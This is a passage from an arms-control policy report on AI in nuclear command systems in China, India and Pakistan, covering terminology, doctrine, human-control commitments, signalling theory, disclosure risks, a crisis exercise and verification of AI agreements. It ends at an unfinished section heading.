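The meaning of NC3 also varies. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command systems, according to the SIPRI paper *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The US definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, making decisions and directing forces. Two specialists could therefore agree to keep AI out of NC3 but disagree about whether a warning radar is part of it. US officials also tend to say "launch under attack" where many analysts say "launch on warning", but both terms mean launching missiles before any enemy warhead explodes.

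A glossary that records how each government uses a term would prevent most of the confusion without requiring participants to adopt a single set of definitions. Indian participants may still be wary of the glossary. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, reports India's concern that too much attention to the risks of AI could lead to the "stigmatization" of technologies that developing countries need. To address this concern, the glossary could describe what a system does without classing it as safe or dangerous.

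### Doctrine and new forces

The most useful questions about doctrine concern readiness. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Some analysts see India's canister-stored missiles as a step towards a similar ability, and India has reportedly negotiated with Russia for a long-range warning radar. Neither the canisters nor the radar talks show that India plans to launch on warning. An Indian participant could explain how much the canisters shorten the time to launch, and whether India would still wait to confirm a nuclear explosion before ordering a launch.

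Pakistani participants will not say how far an Indian advance would have to go before Pakistan used a nuclear weapon, because Pakistan relies on that uncertainty to deter an attack. Pressing them on this would waste the session, but they may be more willing to say which movements their forces make purely for protection.

In force modernisation, a mistaken belief about AI can lead directly to new weapons. Su and colleagues, citing Pakistani analysts, report that Pakistan is developing multiple-warhead missiles partly to overcome Indian missile defences that incorporate AI. Saalman's survey of early 2026, however, found only a few Indian academic studies of AI in missile defence. Pakistan may be building warheads against a capability that India does not have, or India may have kept the capability secret. An Indian engineer could at least explain which parts of an interception AI can speed up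 and which depend on radar and rockets.

Participants will disagree more sharply about submarines. In the workshops that Saalman and Topychkanov organised, a Pakistani expert said that India's submarine missiles had made a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely, and cited India's deployment of nuclear-powered submarines during the 2019 crisis. Indian experts strongly disagreed, and one called the submarines' second-strike capability a "cornerstone of strategic stability". Both views depend on what the missiles are for. A convener could ask the Indian side what Pakistan should conclude when a submarine leaves port, and ask the Pakistani side what it concluded in 2019.

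Discussing Pakistan's short-range missiles, an Indian expert suggested a regional ban on nuclear systems with ranges of up to 500 kilometres but doubted it was achievable, because "what is tactical to one country is strategic to another". The session should let each side name the systems that worry it most, so that the discussion does not focus only on India's submarines or Pakistan's Nasr missile.

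### Dividing AI by function

It is better for the convener to ask governments about one function of AI at a time than to ask whether they use AI in their nuclear forces, because a yes to the broad question could mean almost anything. Stefanovich describes a neural network, proposed in 2018, to predict how much longer the Russian rocket force's equipment will keep working. A mistake by that program might waste a spare part or delay a repair, whereas a mistake by warning software could help start a war. The broad question also makes it more likely that a government will refuse to discuss the subject at all. With narrower questions, it can talk about maintenance or image analysis and stay silent about launch orders.

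Stefanovich separates AI that informs decisions at headquarters from AI on board weapons because the two have different safeguards. At headquarters, people can question a result, compare it with another source or wait. He sees a danger that commanders there will keep formal authority while machines supply all the information they act on. Once a weapon has been launched, its operators may be unable to contact it. The hot, electrically charged gas around a hypersonic glider interferes with its signals, and a message to an underwater drone may not arrive or may give away the drone's position. Engineers therefore have to build safeguards into such weapons before launch, for example by restricting where they can go and what they can attack.

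Three systems that India, Pakistan and China might discuss show how the division works.

| System | What it produces | Main safeguard | Question for the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence with target recognition | An identification, and sometimes a shot | Limits set in advance on where and when it may fire by itself | Does it switch to automatic fire in a crisis, and who can stop it? |
| Image-analysis tool | A list of possible launchers or new construction | An analyst with a second source and time to check | Can a location reach a missile unit before a person has reviewed it? |
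| Early-warning aid | An estimate of what is coming and what it will hit | An independent sensor and an officer who may doubt the result | What happens if the officer cannot confirm the warning in time? |

The air-defence system belongs with the on-board weapons, even though its computer may be in a ground vehicle, because it can act within seconds on its own identification of a target. Maaike Verbruggen, a contributor to Topychkanov's volume, notes that the American Aegis and Patriot systems have recognised targets automatically for decades. She saw no sign in 2020 that newer AI would improve air defence enough to change relations between nuclear powers. The talks should therefore spend less time on whether AI makes India's or China's defences impenetrable and more on how to keep them from shooting down the wrong aircraft.

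Verbruggen says the image-analysis tool would likely be used to spot military construction, the movement of mobile launchers and changes at bases. It is a headquarters system as long as an analyst reviews its findings. If it sends coordinates straight to a missile unit without that review, it becomes part of a weapon. Pakistani planners who worry about Indian satellites would learn more from knowing how many people check a detection before a strike than from an accuracy figure.

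The early-warning aid is harder to classify because it informs people at headquarters who may have almost no time to use their authority. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had reason to make India's strike sound reckless, but if the figure is even roughly right, an officer could do little more than accept or reject the software's output. A convener should therefore add the time available for a decision as a criterion in Stefanovich's division.

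Designers of warning software also face a trade-off between errors, because software set to miss fewer attacks will usually raise more false alarms. Su and colleagues report that some states fear missing a stealthy, precise attack on their nuclear forces, and that this fear could speed the adoption of AI. Each side could say which error worries it more without revealing its software's settings. A country that mainly fears a missed attack will probably react more strongly to an ambiguous radar track, and its neighbour would benefit from knowing this before testing a missile.

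### Rules on use and limits on development

The overlap between military and civilian AI helps explain why most of the experts whom Saalman and Topychkanov consulted preferred rules on how AI is used. For instance, a ban on software that recognises missile launchers would be hard to separate from a ban on software that recognises lorries. Inspectors could not easily tell the two kinds of software apart in a laboratory, and a company could retrain one to do the other's task.

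Support was clearest for an Indian nuclear expert's argument that agreements on how states use hypersonic gliders were more realistic than limits on developing them. A majority of those present agreed. Saalman and Topychkanov do not report a separate count for AI. Some participants still wanted to limit the weapons themselves. An Indian military expert wanted a freeze or ban on dual-capable weapons, and a Russian expert wanted to ban medium-range missiles in silos.

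Su and colleagues reach a similar view by considering governments' incentives. They think states will rarely give up a technology that might bring an advantage, and they suggest rules on behaviour modelled on two Soviet–US agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. Those agreements governed how American and Soviet forces behaved near each other without restricting what either country could build.

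A rule on use leaves the state with the capability, so the state can break the rule on the first day of a war. Many uses of AI are also invisible from outside. Pakistan could not tell whether an Indian officer had reviewed a computer's advice, but its radar could show whether an Indian drone had come within an agreed distance of a nuclear site. The talks should favour rules whose violation the other side could see.

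As an exception, Su and colleagues suggest banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems now, while no state is thought to operate one. The ban might have to cover every dual-capable platform, since a government could otherwise describe a nuclear-capable drone as conventional. A ban that broad would be much harder for China, India and Pakistan to accept.

### Conduct in a crisis

The last agenda item is an exercise to test what the earlier sessions achieved. US experts suggested basing it on the 2019 crisis, but Saalman and Topychkanov ranked generic scenarios higher because reliving a real crisis would probably drive participants away.

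The organisers could give two teams an invented case. A surveillance drone loses contact with its operator, crosses the border and circles near a missile base, and software on the ground labels it as armed. One team knows about the lost connection but not its cause. The other has ten minutes to respond. The organisers then change one fact at a time. They might tell the second team that a person, not the software, identified the drone, or let the first team telephone the second. Afterwards each team writes down what it believed the other intended, and the organisers compare the answers.

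Another scenario could involve an NC3 failure during conventional fighting. Indian, Pakistani and US experts at the SIPRI workshops agreed that cyberattacks on NC3 were a serious long-term threat. A Pakistani expert pointed out that the lack of information about either country's NC3 was an obstacle to any agreement. Participants could discuss how a commander might distinguish a technical fault from a cyberattack, and what the commander would do while unsure. They would not need to describe the real networks to do this.

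### What the three governments have said and done

All three governments have endorsed human control in some form, and none has opposed discussing military AI at the United Nations. The table lists their most relevant statements alongside their recent diplomatic choices.

| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on human control | November 2025: humans should control "relevant" weapon systems | February 2026: humans would decide on nuclear use | November 2026: humans must control nuclear use, and AI must never target NC3 |
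| UN resolution on AI in NC3, December 2025 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Outcome of the 2026 REAIM summit | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed |

Pakistan has made the most specific proposal. Its UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council in November 2026 that AI systems "must never be used to target" nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). He also called for restraint and confidence-building measures to guard against miscalculation. He wanted governments to discuss these issues in UN forums open to every state, so he was not offering talks with India.

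The word "target" in Pakistan's proposal needs defining. It could cover only an AI-guided strike on a command post, or also cyberattacks and the use of AI to find the post in satellite images. India's strike on Nur Khan air base in May 2025 helps explain Pakistan's interest. Su and colleagues report that India's BrahMos missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition in that conflict, but they rely on an article by Zahir Kazmi, the Pakistani arms control adviser. India could answer that it struck an air base. The two sides would have to decide whether the proposal protects a conventional base close to a nuclear headquarters before they could discuss it seriously.

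India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament on 24 February 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to Ballawar. This statement updates the finding by Su and colleagues, four months earlier, that India had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. India had also told the UN in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight were essential in military AI, and had listed five principles for trustworthy systems: reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) soon, because political leaders keep close control of nuclear weapons.

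Indian specialists are also willing to raise the subject in China. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026) reported that Sujan Chinoy, who heads a defence institute in New Delhi, had told the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing that AI was shortening the time for decisions and urgently needed global norms. He spoke as an expert, but his institute could help staff the Indian team.

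China's position is less specific on nuclear weapons, apart from Xi's joint statement with Biden in 2024. China and the United States also discussed AI at a presidential summit in September 2026 and planned a follow-on dialogue, according to SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026). China is therefore willing to discuss AI with a nuclear rival, but it is uncertain whether it would do so with India, because it is reluctant to recognise India's arsenal.

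The December 2025 vote on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) shows the limits of agreement on human control. In resolution 80/23, its first on the subject, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

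Pakistan objected that the text did not cover the full range of nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, and that it ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and what they disclose about them. Its later demand that AI never target NC3 fits the first objection, since a rival's missile or satellite is outside Pakistan's command system.

RSIS describes China's reasoning only as similar to that of the other recognised nuclear powers, but those powers gave two different reasons. Russia thought the Assembly was acting too early, before nuclear-armed states had discussed the matter among themselves, while Britain, France and the United States objected that the text left out the benefits of AI. Chinese participants should be asked which objection they share, because only Russia's would be a reason to hold talks among nuclear-armed states.

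Ballawar attributes India's abstention to a worry that the text neglected the security of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He used to work in India's foreign ministry, but this is his interpretation, not an official explanation of the vote. The Assembly put the subject on its committee's agenda again for 2026, so a convener should look for newer votes and explanations before sending invitations.

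The Assembly's broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan were not among the states the United Nations listed as opposing it or abstaining. This suggests that the three object less to discussing military AI than to a text about their nuclear command systems. The resolution also set up informal exchanges in Geneva, where diplomats from the three countries could meet without arranging regional talks.

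The governments divided again at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that the outcome document's principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, including Pakistan but not China or India.

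Pakistan had also endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024, which mentioned human control of nuclear decisions. China and India did not sign the later document, and neither did the United States. A government may decline to sign because it dislikes the forum, one of the principles or the idea of a joint text, so the lack of Chinese and Indian signatures does not show that either country rejects human responsibility. The convener should ask the Chinese and Indian participants why their governments did not sign.

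### What "human control" leaves unsettled

China, India and Pakistan could probably all agree to a statement that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues found that states which accept this principle have yet to say which actions it covers. Governments also leave the related terms undefined. A promise of human control could mean that a machine must wait for a person's approval, usually called "human in the loop", or that it may proceed unless a person stops it, usually called "human on the loop".

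Official promises of human control over nuclear use can differ widely in scope. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, while Misri referred only to the decision itself. A state could keep his promise and still let software detect an attack, estimate the damage, choose the targets and recommend a reply, as long as a person gave the order.

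A promise to keep a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons may also be temporary. The commander of Russia's rocket forces said in December 2024 that replacing the human was "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet fully studied. That reason would no longer apply if the technology improved. Su and colleagues cite some experts who consider such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless there are standards for judging them.

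India's published command structure offers a way to make the discussion concrete. Besides the political council that authorises use, it includes an executive council that supplies advice, and a cabinet committee has reviewed readiness, targeting and the procedures for alert and launch. Participants could go through equivalent stages for each country and ask:

- At which stages must a person act, and at which may software proceed unless someone objects?
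- Does the person see any evidence that has not passed through the same software?
- May the software recommend nuclear use, or only report what its sensors have detected?
- How long does the person have, and what happens if nobody answers?
- Can leaders authorise a launch in advance, or delegate that authority if an attack cuts them off?
- Does the promise cover conventional weapons that could strike nuclear forces or NC3?
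- Can anyone recall or disable the weapon after launch?
- Would the promise still hold if AI became more reliable than people?

Governments will keep some answers secret, particularly on delegation, because an enemy could use them to plan an attack on the leadership. Participants can still learn from a refusal if they record it. If two governments both refuse to say what happens when an officer does not respond, they have at least learned that their shared phrase does not answer that question.

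Asking these questions could also make diplomatic agreement harder to reach, since vague wording is easier to sign. Even the short phrase has drawn objections. According to Su and colleagues, the United States left nuclear decisions out of the updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI after officials from non-nuclear states objected, fearing that a rule requiring humans to make the decision might seem to legitimise nuclear use. Officials from a host country such as Sri Lanka or Nepal might raise the same objection. The regional talks could respond by stating on record that describing how nuclear decisions are made does not mean approving of them.

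### A sample agenda for three meetings

Each pair of countries would hold its own series of these meetings.

| Meeting | Papers to bring | Sessions | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terms and positions | One page from each side on how its government uses AI, NC3, launch on warning and human control | Compare the definitions; explain the UN and REAIM decisions; work through the questions on human control | A glossary that marks disagreements and refusals |
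| 2. Doctrine and forces | Each side's list of the three rival systems that worry it most, with reasons | Discuss readiness and protective movements; respond to each listed system | A list of beliefs that the other side confirmed, disputed or would not discuss |
| 3. AI and crisis conduct | Short technical papers on air defence, image analysis and early warning | Examine each system's safeguards; play the drone scenario; discuss which rules on use the other side could observe | A private note for officials on possible rules and unanswered questions |

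Two days should be enough for each of the first two meetings, but the third needs an extra day for the exercise. Holding the meetings about three months apart would give participants time to brief officials and return with corrections. If Chinese participants decline to discuss nuclear doctrine with Indians, the convener can move the technical papers on air defence and image analysis to the second meeting and leave early warning, which depends most on doctrine, until last.

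## Exchanging information without exposing the forces

An Indian participant may tell Pakistanis that India's software cannot find most of their missile launchers. India would have reason to say this even if it were false, because Pakistan would do less to hide its launchers if it felt safe. Participants therefore have to judge how far to believe what they hear. They also have to decide what they can safely reveal, since a detail that makes a statement convincing may help the other side plan an attack.

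### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender gives only a rough report, such as "few" or "many" instead of a number. Reports become more informative as their interests move closer together.

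India and Pakistan both want to avoid a war started by a false alarm, so they could be fairly frank about how warning software fails. Their interests conflict over whether India can find Pakistani launchers, and Pakistan would learn little from an unsupported Indian assurance about that.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) applies similar reasoning to crises. Governments know more than their rivals about their own strength and willingness to fight, and they can gain by exaggerating or hiding either. In Fearon's model, one state announces what it would fight to defend, and its rival then decides how much to seize. If announcements carry no penalty, every state will make whichever one leads to the smallest seizure, whether or not it would fight. The rival therefore learns nothing, and the risk of war stays the same.

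German leaders discounted Russian statements in this way in July 1914. On 18 July their foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect in Berlin.

Fearon concedes that statements a state loses nothing by making can matter more when states deal with each other repeatedly and can build a reputation. That is a reason to hold regular meetings instead of a single conference. But India and Pakistan would start with poor reputations. A Pakistani expert in Saalman and Topychkanov's study complained of "missed opportunities and violations" under earlier agreements, including the Lahore Declaration.

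A costly signal is a statement or action that would be less attractive to a state with something to hide. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes sunk costs, which a government incurs at once, from tied hands, where it incurs costs later if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI. They add instalment costs, which a government commits to incurring over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but can later recover.

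India could signal that it does not plan to hunt Pakistan's mobile launchers by moving its fastest conventional missiles out of range of the launchers' bases. An attacker needs such missiles to hit a launcher before it drives away, so India would be reluctant to move them if it did plan to hunt launchers. Pakistan could watch for the missiles' return. India could also publicly promise that a person will review every target its software finds. This would be a weaker signal, because Indian voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to Pakistan. Patell and Guest have the same doubt about American voters.

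In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) concluded that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A gesture has to be risky enough to deter a state that plans to cheat, yet safe enough for an honest state to attempt. Kydd applied the theory to the concessions that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, made near the end of the cold war. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of Kydd's model, found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted, though its players had much less to lose than governments do.

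Even a convincing signal can go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that a state that is restrained while weak may become aggressive once it is strong, and that new leaders may want different things. India's software will improve and its government will change, so Pakistan would have good reason to discount a five-year-old assurance.

These models also assume that listeners weigh evidence correctly. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe. A Pakistani officer convinced that India planned a first strike might see the removal of Indian missiles as a trick.

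### How much a statement should change Pakistan's belief

The numbers in this example are invented. Pakistan thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that India's AI can find most of Pakistan's launchers. It also thinks India would make a reassuring statement 80 per cent of the time if its AI lacked this ability, and 60 per cent of the time if its AI had it.

Out of 100 such cases, India has the ability in 40 and makes the statement in 24 of them. It lacks the ability in 60 and makes the statement in 48 of them. When Pakistan hears the statement, the chance that India has the ability is therefore 24 out of 72, or 33 per cent, only seven percentage points below what Pakistan believed before.

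Now suppose that a false statement would harm India or could be detected, so that India would make the statement only 10 per cent of the time if it had the ability. Of the 52 cases in which India made the statement, it would have the ability in 4 and lack it in 48. Pakistan's belief that India has the ability would fall to 4 out of 52, or about 8 per cent.

| | Free statement | Costly or checkable statement |
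|---|---|---|
| India makes it if it lacks the ability | 80% | 80% |
| India makes it if it has the ability | 60% | 10% |
| Pakistan's belief after the statement | 33% | 8% |
| Pakistan's belief if India stays silent | 57% | 75% |

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, as the alarm example did, so the result depends on the starting belief. If Pakistan were more suspicious and began at 80 per cent, it would be at 75 per cent after the free statement and 33 per cent after the costly one.

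The bottom row of the table shows that Pakistan would also learn from India's silence. Its average belief over all 100 cases stays at 40 per cent in both columns, because the cases in which it grows more worried offset those in which it relaxes. Talks therefore cannot be expected to make Pakistan less afraid on average, but a good exchange can bring its belief closer to the truth.

In real talks, silence would probably reveal less than the table suggests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Under verifiable disclosure, a listener has reason to suspect the worst of anyone who refuses to answer. But India might also refuse because it was worried about China. If, for this reason, an India without the ability made the checkable statement only 30 per cent of the time, India's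 silence would raise Pakistan's belief that it had the ability only from 40 to 46 per cent.

### Disclosures from safe to dangerous

The table ranks five kinds of information by how much each could help an attacker. The ranking is approximate, since a careless answer about procedures can do more harm than revealing an old radar's location.

| Disclosure | Example | What a rival could learn | Danger to the forces |
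|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and review procedures | Who must approve a target that software suggests | Whether a software error could lead straight to a strike | Low, if the answer leaves out timings |
| Research budgets | Yearly spending on military image recognition | The direction and rough size of a programme | Low to moderate |
| Test standards | The error rate a system must achieve, and in what conditions | How far its users have reason to trust it | Moderate, because untested conditions suggest ways to fool it |
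| System locations | The positions of radars, drones or launchers | What is within reach of a border | High for anything that survives by hiding |
| Sensor performance | The smallest object a satellite can identify | Whether a fear of surveillance is justified | Very high, because a rival can learn to evade the sensor |

The safest disclosures often reveal the least about capability. Figures for sensor performance would do the most to help Pakistan judge whether its launchers are safe, but India is least likely to provide them. Information about review procedures would help Pakistan judge a different risk, that a mistaken detection could set off an attack before anyone noticed the mistake.

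States can easily publish their research budgets, but the figures are easy to misread. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose AI models have made it cheaper to adapt civilian AI for military use. A small military budget is therefore weak evidence of a small capability, particularly in China, where companies have built many of these models.

Test standards are useful only if they are specific. In June 2026 the United States launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that such commitments need supporting evidence and asks how much confidence current test methods can justify. Another government cannot tell from the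 American promise what test result would keep the system out of service. China, India and Pakistan could tell each other more by stating the required error rate and the test conditions, and by naming the official who can stop a system that fails.

Under a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan already exchange lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January. The listed facilities are fixed, and each side discloses their locations so that the other will not attack them. Disclosing the locations of mobile launchers would instead make them easier to attack, because they depend on concealment to survive.

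A Chinese expert in Saalman and Topychkanov's study wanted India and Pakistan to exchange much more information, including details of military budgets, force levels, doctrine, the location and organisation of commands, and unexplained nuclear incidents. The proposal did not include China. Saalman and Topychkanov warn that further details of deployments and doctrine could be useful in military operations. Topychkanov suggests the openness of European and North American states as a model for a more modest step, publishing more about military AI research.

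### Why small arsenals depend on concealment

A state with few nuclear weapons can lose most of them if an enemy learns where they are. Topychkanov therefore accepts that some ambiguity is useful to China, India and Pakistan, and that too much transparency could leave their limited arsenals open to attack. This objection to transparency is strongest for Pakistan, which has the smallest arsenal and no missile submarines. It also applies to India's few submarines and, despite the recent growth of China's arsenal, to Chinese mobile missiles.

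The usual reply is that a state can explain its procedures without revealing where its forces are. If Pakistan described which officials must agree before launchers leave their bases, that would not help an Indian officer find hidden launchers.

However, disclosing some procedures does reveal information about locations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pakistan hides 50 launchers among 1,000 possible sites, and that an attacker has 100 missiles, each able to destroy one site. Firing at random, the attacker would destroy five launchers on average. If Pakistan disclosed that its launchers always stay close to a paved road, and only 200 of the sites are near one, the attacker would destroy 25 on average.

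Timings are sensitive for the same reason. If India disclosed that its officers take eight minutes to confirm a warning, an enemy would know how quickly its missiles had to arrive. Contact between serving officers is also risky. Saalman and Topychkanov doubt that India and Pakistan could exchange liaison officers between their nuclear command centres, because each would worry about espionage.

As a practical safeguard, each delegation could have a former targeting officer read every paper before the other side receives it. The officer would check whether the paper changes where an attacker would look, when it would strike or which sensor it would try to blind. The officer would need to read each new paper alongside earlier ones, because two facts that are harmless separately may be revealing together, and analysis software is good at combining them.

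### When disclosure reveals a real threat

A state sometimes cannot prove its strength without reducing it. Fearon describes how, in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and its chief of staff estimated a roughly 50 percent chance of victory if Japan attacked immediately. Russia might have offered more if it had known Japan's chances were this good. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

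If India could find most of Pakistan's launchers, it would be in Japan's position. It would have little reason to disclose the ability, since Pakistan would respond by hiding its launchers better. The talks are therefore least likely to uncover the threats that matter most, although a refusal or a slip in a technical discussion might reveal one.

If Pakistan learned of a real threat, building decoys and shelters would make its forces safer, but keeping missiles ready to fire at short notice would make a false alarm more dangerous. It would be better for Pakistan to find out in a quiet year, when it had time to choose the safer responses, than in a crisis. Even then, there would be a dangerous period if shelters took years to build and missiles could go on alert in a day.

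Sharing information cannot solve this problem because ignorance is no longer its cause. Fearon calls it a commitment problem. Both states may prefer peace, but neither can promise convincingly that it will not attack first. Let *f* be one state's chance of winning if it attacks first and *s* its chance if the rival does. Let *c* and *d* be the costs of war to the two states, as a share of the value of what they are disputing. No peaceful settlement will hold if:

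*f* − *s* > *c* + *d*

Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if its opponent does, a difference of 50 percentage points. If war does each state damage worth a fifth of the value in dispute, the total is 40 per cent, which is less than the advantage of striking first, so one side will always be tempted to attack. If the damage to each state exceeds everything it hopes to win, as it almost certainly would in a nuclear war, neither has a reason to attack. AI that finds missile launchers is dangerous partly because it could lead an attacker to expect little retaliation and therefore little damage. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely rule out every settlement, and more often reduce the number that both sides would keep.

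If a disclosure confirms a threat, the two sides would have to move from explaining their forces to discussing limits on them. For example, India could offer to keep certain missiles away from the border, and Pakistan could offer not to raise its alert level. Before any technical session, a convener should ask both delegations how they would report bad news to their governments and what they could propose at the same time. Otherwise a Pakistani expert might go home with a warning but no proposal for reducing the threat.

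### A crisis exercise with invented states

An exercise lets participants see how they would interpret a warning without revealing what their real forces would do. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, from a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, recommends including costly signals in table-top exercises with rival states as well as allies. The US Naval Postgraduate School has already run unofficial South Asian crisis simulations, and published reports on them in 2013 and 2016. An exercise on AI could run as follows:

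1. The organisers invent two nuclear-armed neighbours, Arden and Brill, with a disputed border and missiles that arrive within minutes. After a bombing in Brill, Arden moves launchers out of their bases to protect them. The organisers write on a sealed sheet that Arden has no plan to fire.
2. The teams go to separate rooms and see only what their own government would know. Each player privately writes down the chance that the other state is about to attack.
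3. Software in Brill reports that Arden is preparing to launch, with "87 per cent confidence". The organisers do not explain what the figure measures.
4. Each player in Brill has five minutes to write a new estimate, a guess at Arden's intention and a recommended response. The players do this before any discussion, so that they do not simply follow the most senior officer.
5. The team agrees on a response. The organisers tell Arden's team only what its sensors would detect, and those players write down their own interpretations.
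6. A fresh team plays Brill in the same crisis with one extra page, which Arden supplied in peacetime. It explains how Arden disperses launchers for protection.
7. The organisers open the sealed sheet and compare it with what each player wrote.

Suppose the first Brill team's average estimate of the chance of an attack rose from 15 to 70 per cent after the warning, while the fresh team's rose from 15 to 40. The extra page may have helped, though with five or six players on each team the difference could easily be chance. The organisers should also run a version in which Arden really is about to attack. If the page made players equally calm in that version, it would have led them to ignore a real danger.

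Indians could play Arden and Pakistanis could play Brill, then swap roles. Players often see more easily why a protective step looks threatening after they have received the warning themselves. The same exercise would work for China and India if the organisers lengthened the flight times and had one side keep missiles ready to launch on warning.

An invented crisis is less likely to drive participants away than a replay of the 2019 crisis, and Saalman and Topychkanov suggest that it can take account of past events without imitating them. The organisers can also say that Brill misread Arden, because they decided what Arden intended. Nobody outside the two governments can be sure what India and Pakistan intended at each hour in February 2019. In a replay, players would know how the crisis ended and might feel bound to defend their government's version of it.

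Players may take risks in the exercise that they would avoid in office, because nobody's country is at stake. Separate, private recollections of the 2019 crisis by retired officers would help show whether the players' reactions are realistic.

### What other states can check about software

Arms inspectors usually measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows how software will behave. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their results, but they cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

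A shared test is the nearest substitute. India could put an image-recognition model into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code and keeps its contents secret. Pakistan could supply test images, and both sides would see the score without seeing what the other had supplied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the methods for basic tests are nearly worked out in theory, but that existing hardware may not be secure enough for rival states to rely on.

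Even with secure hardware, India could submit a weak model and keep a better one elsewhere. To rule this out, Pakistan would have to check the software inside India's drones and command posts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting military systems with secure devices that could confirm or even enforce limits on what the AI does. The paper does not settle how a rival could inspect the installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats this use as more speculative than checks on civilian data centres.

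Most research on verification concerns very large AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. The six are security features in the chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The programmes that rely on people could start soonest, while many of the technical tools do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

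*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would suit China and India, since neither is likely to trust a chip that the other supplied. Physical inspection needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, although inspectors cannot watch a site continuously.

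These methods could help with a future agreement on the largest AI models. They would do much less to ease Pakistan's worry about launchers, because a program that recognises vehicles in satellite images can run on far fewer chips than the methods are designed to monitor. Pakistan also wants to know whether India has a capability at all, and inspecting one computer cannot show that no other computer has it.

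The 8 per cent in the earlier example is therefore optimistic for any claim that rests on software tests alone. Suppose Pakistan thought that India, if it had the ability, could still pass such a test 40 per cent of the time by submitting a weaker model. A pass would then lower Pakistan's belief that India had the ability only from 40 to 25 per cent. Procedures are somewhat easier to check. Pakistani visitors could watch an Indian crew handle a target that nobody had reviewed and question the operators separately, though the same crew might skip the review in a war.

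### Shared satellite monitoring

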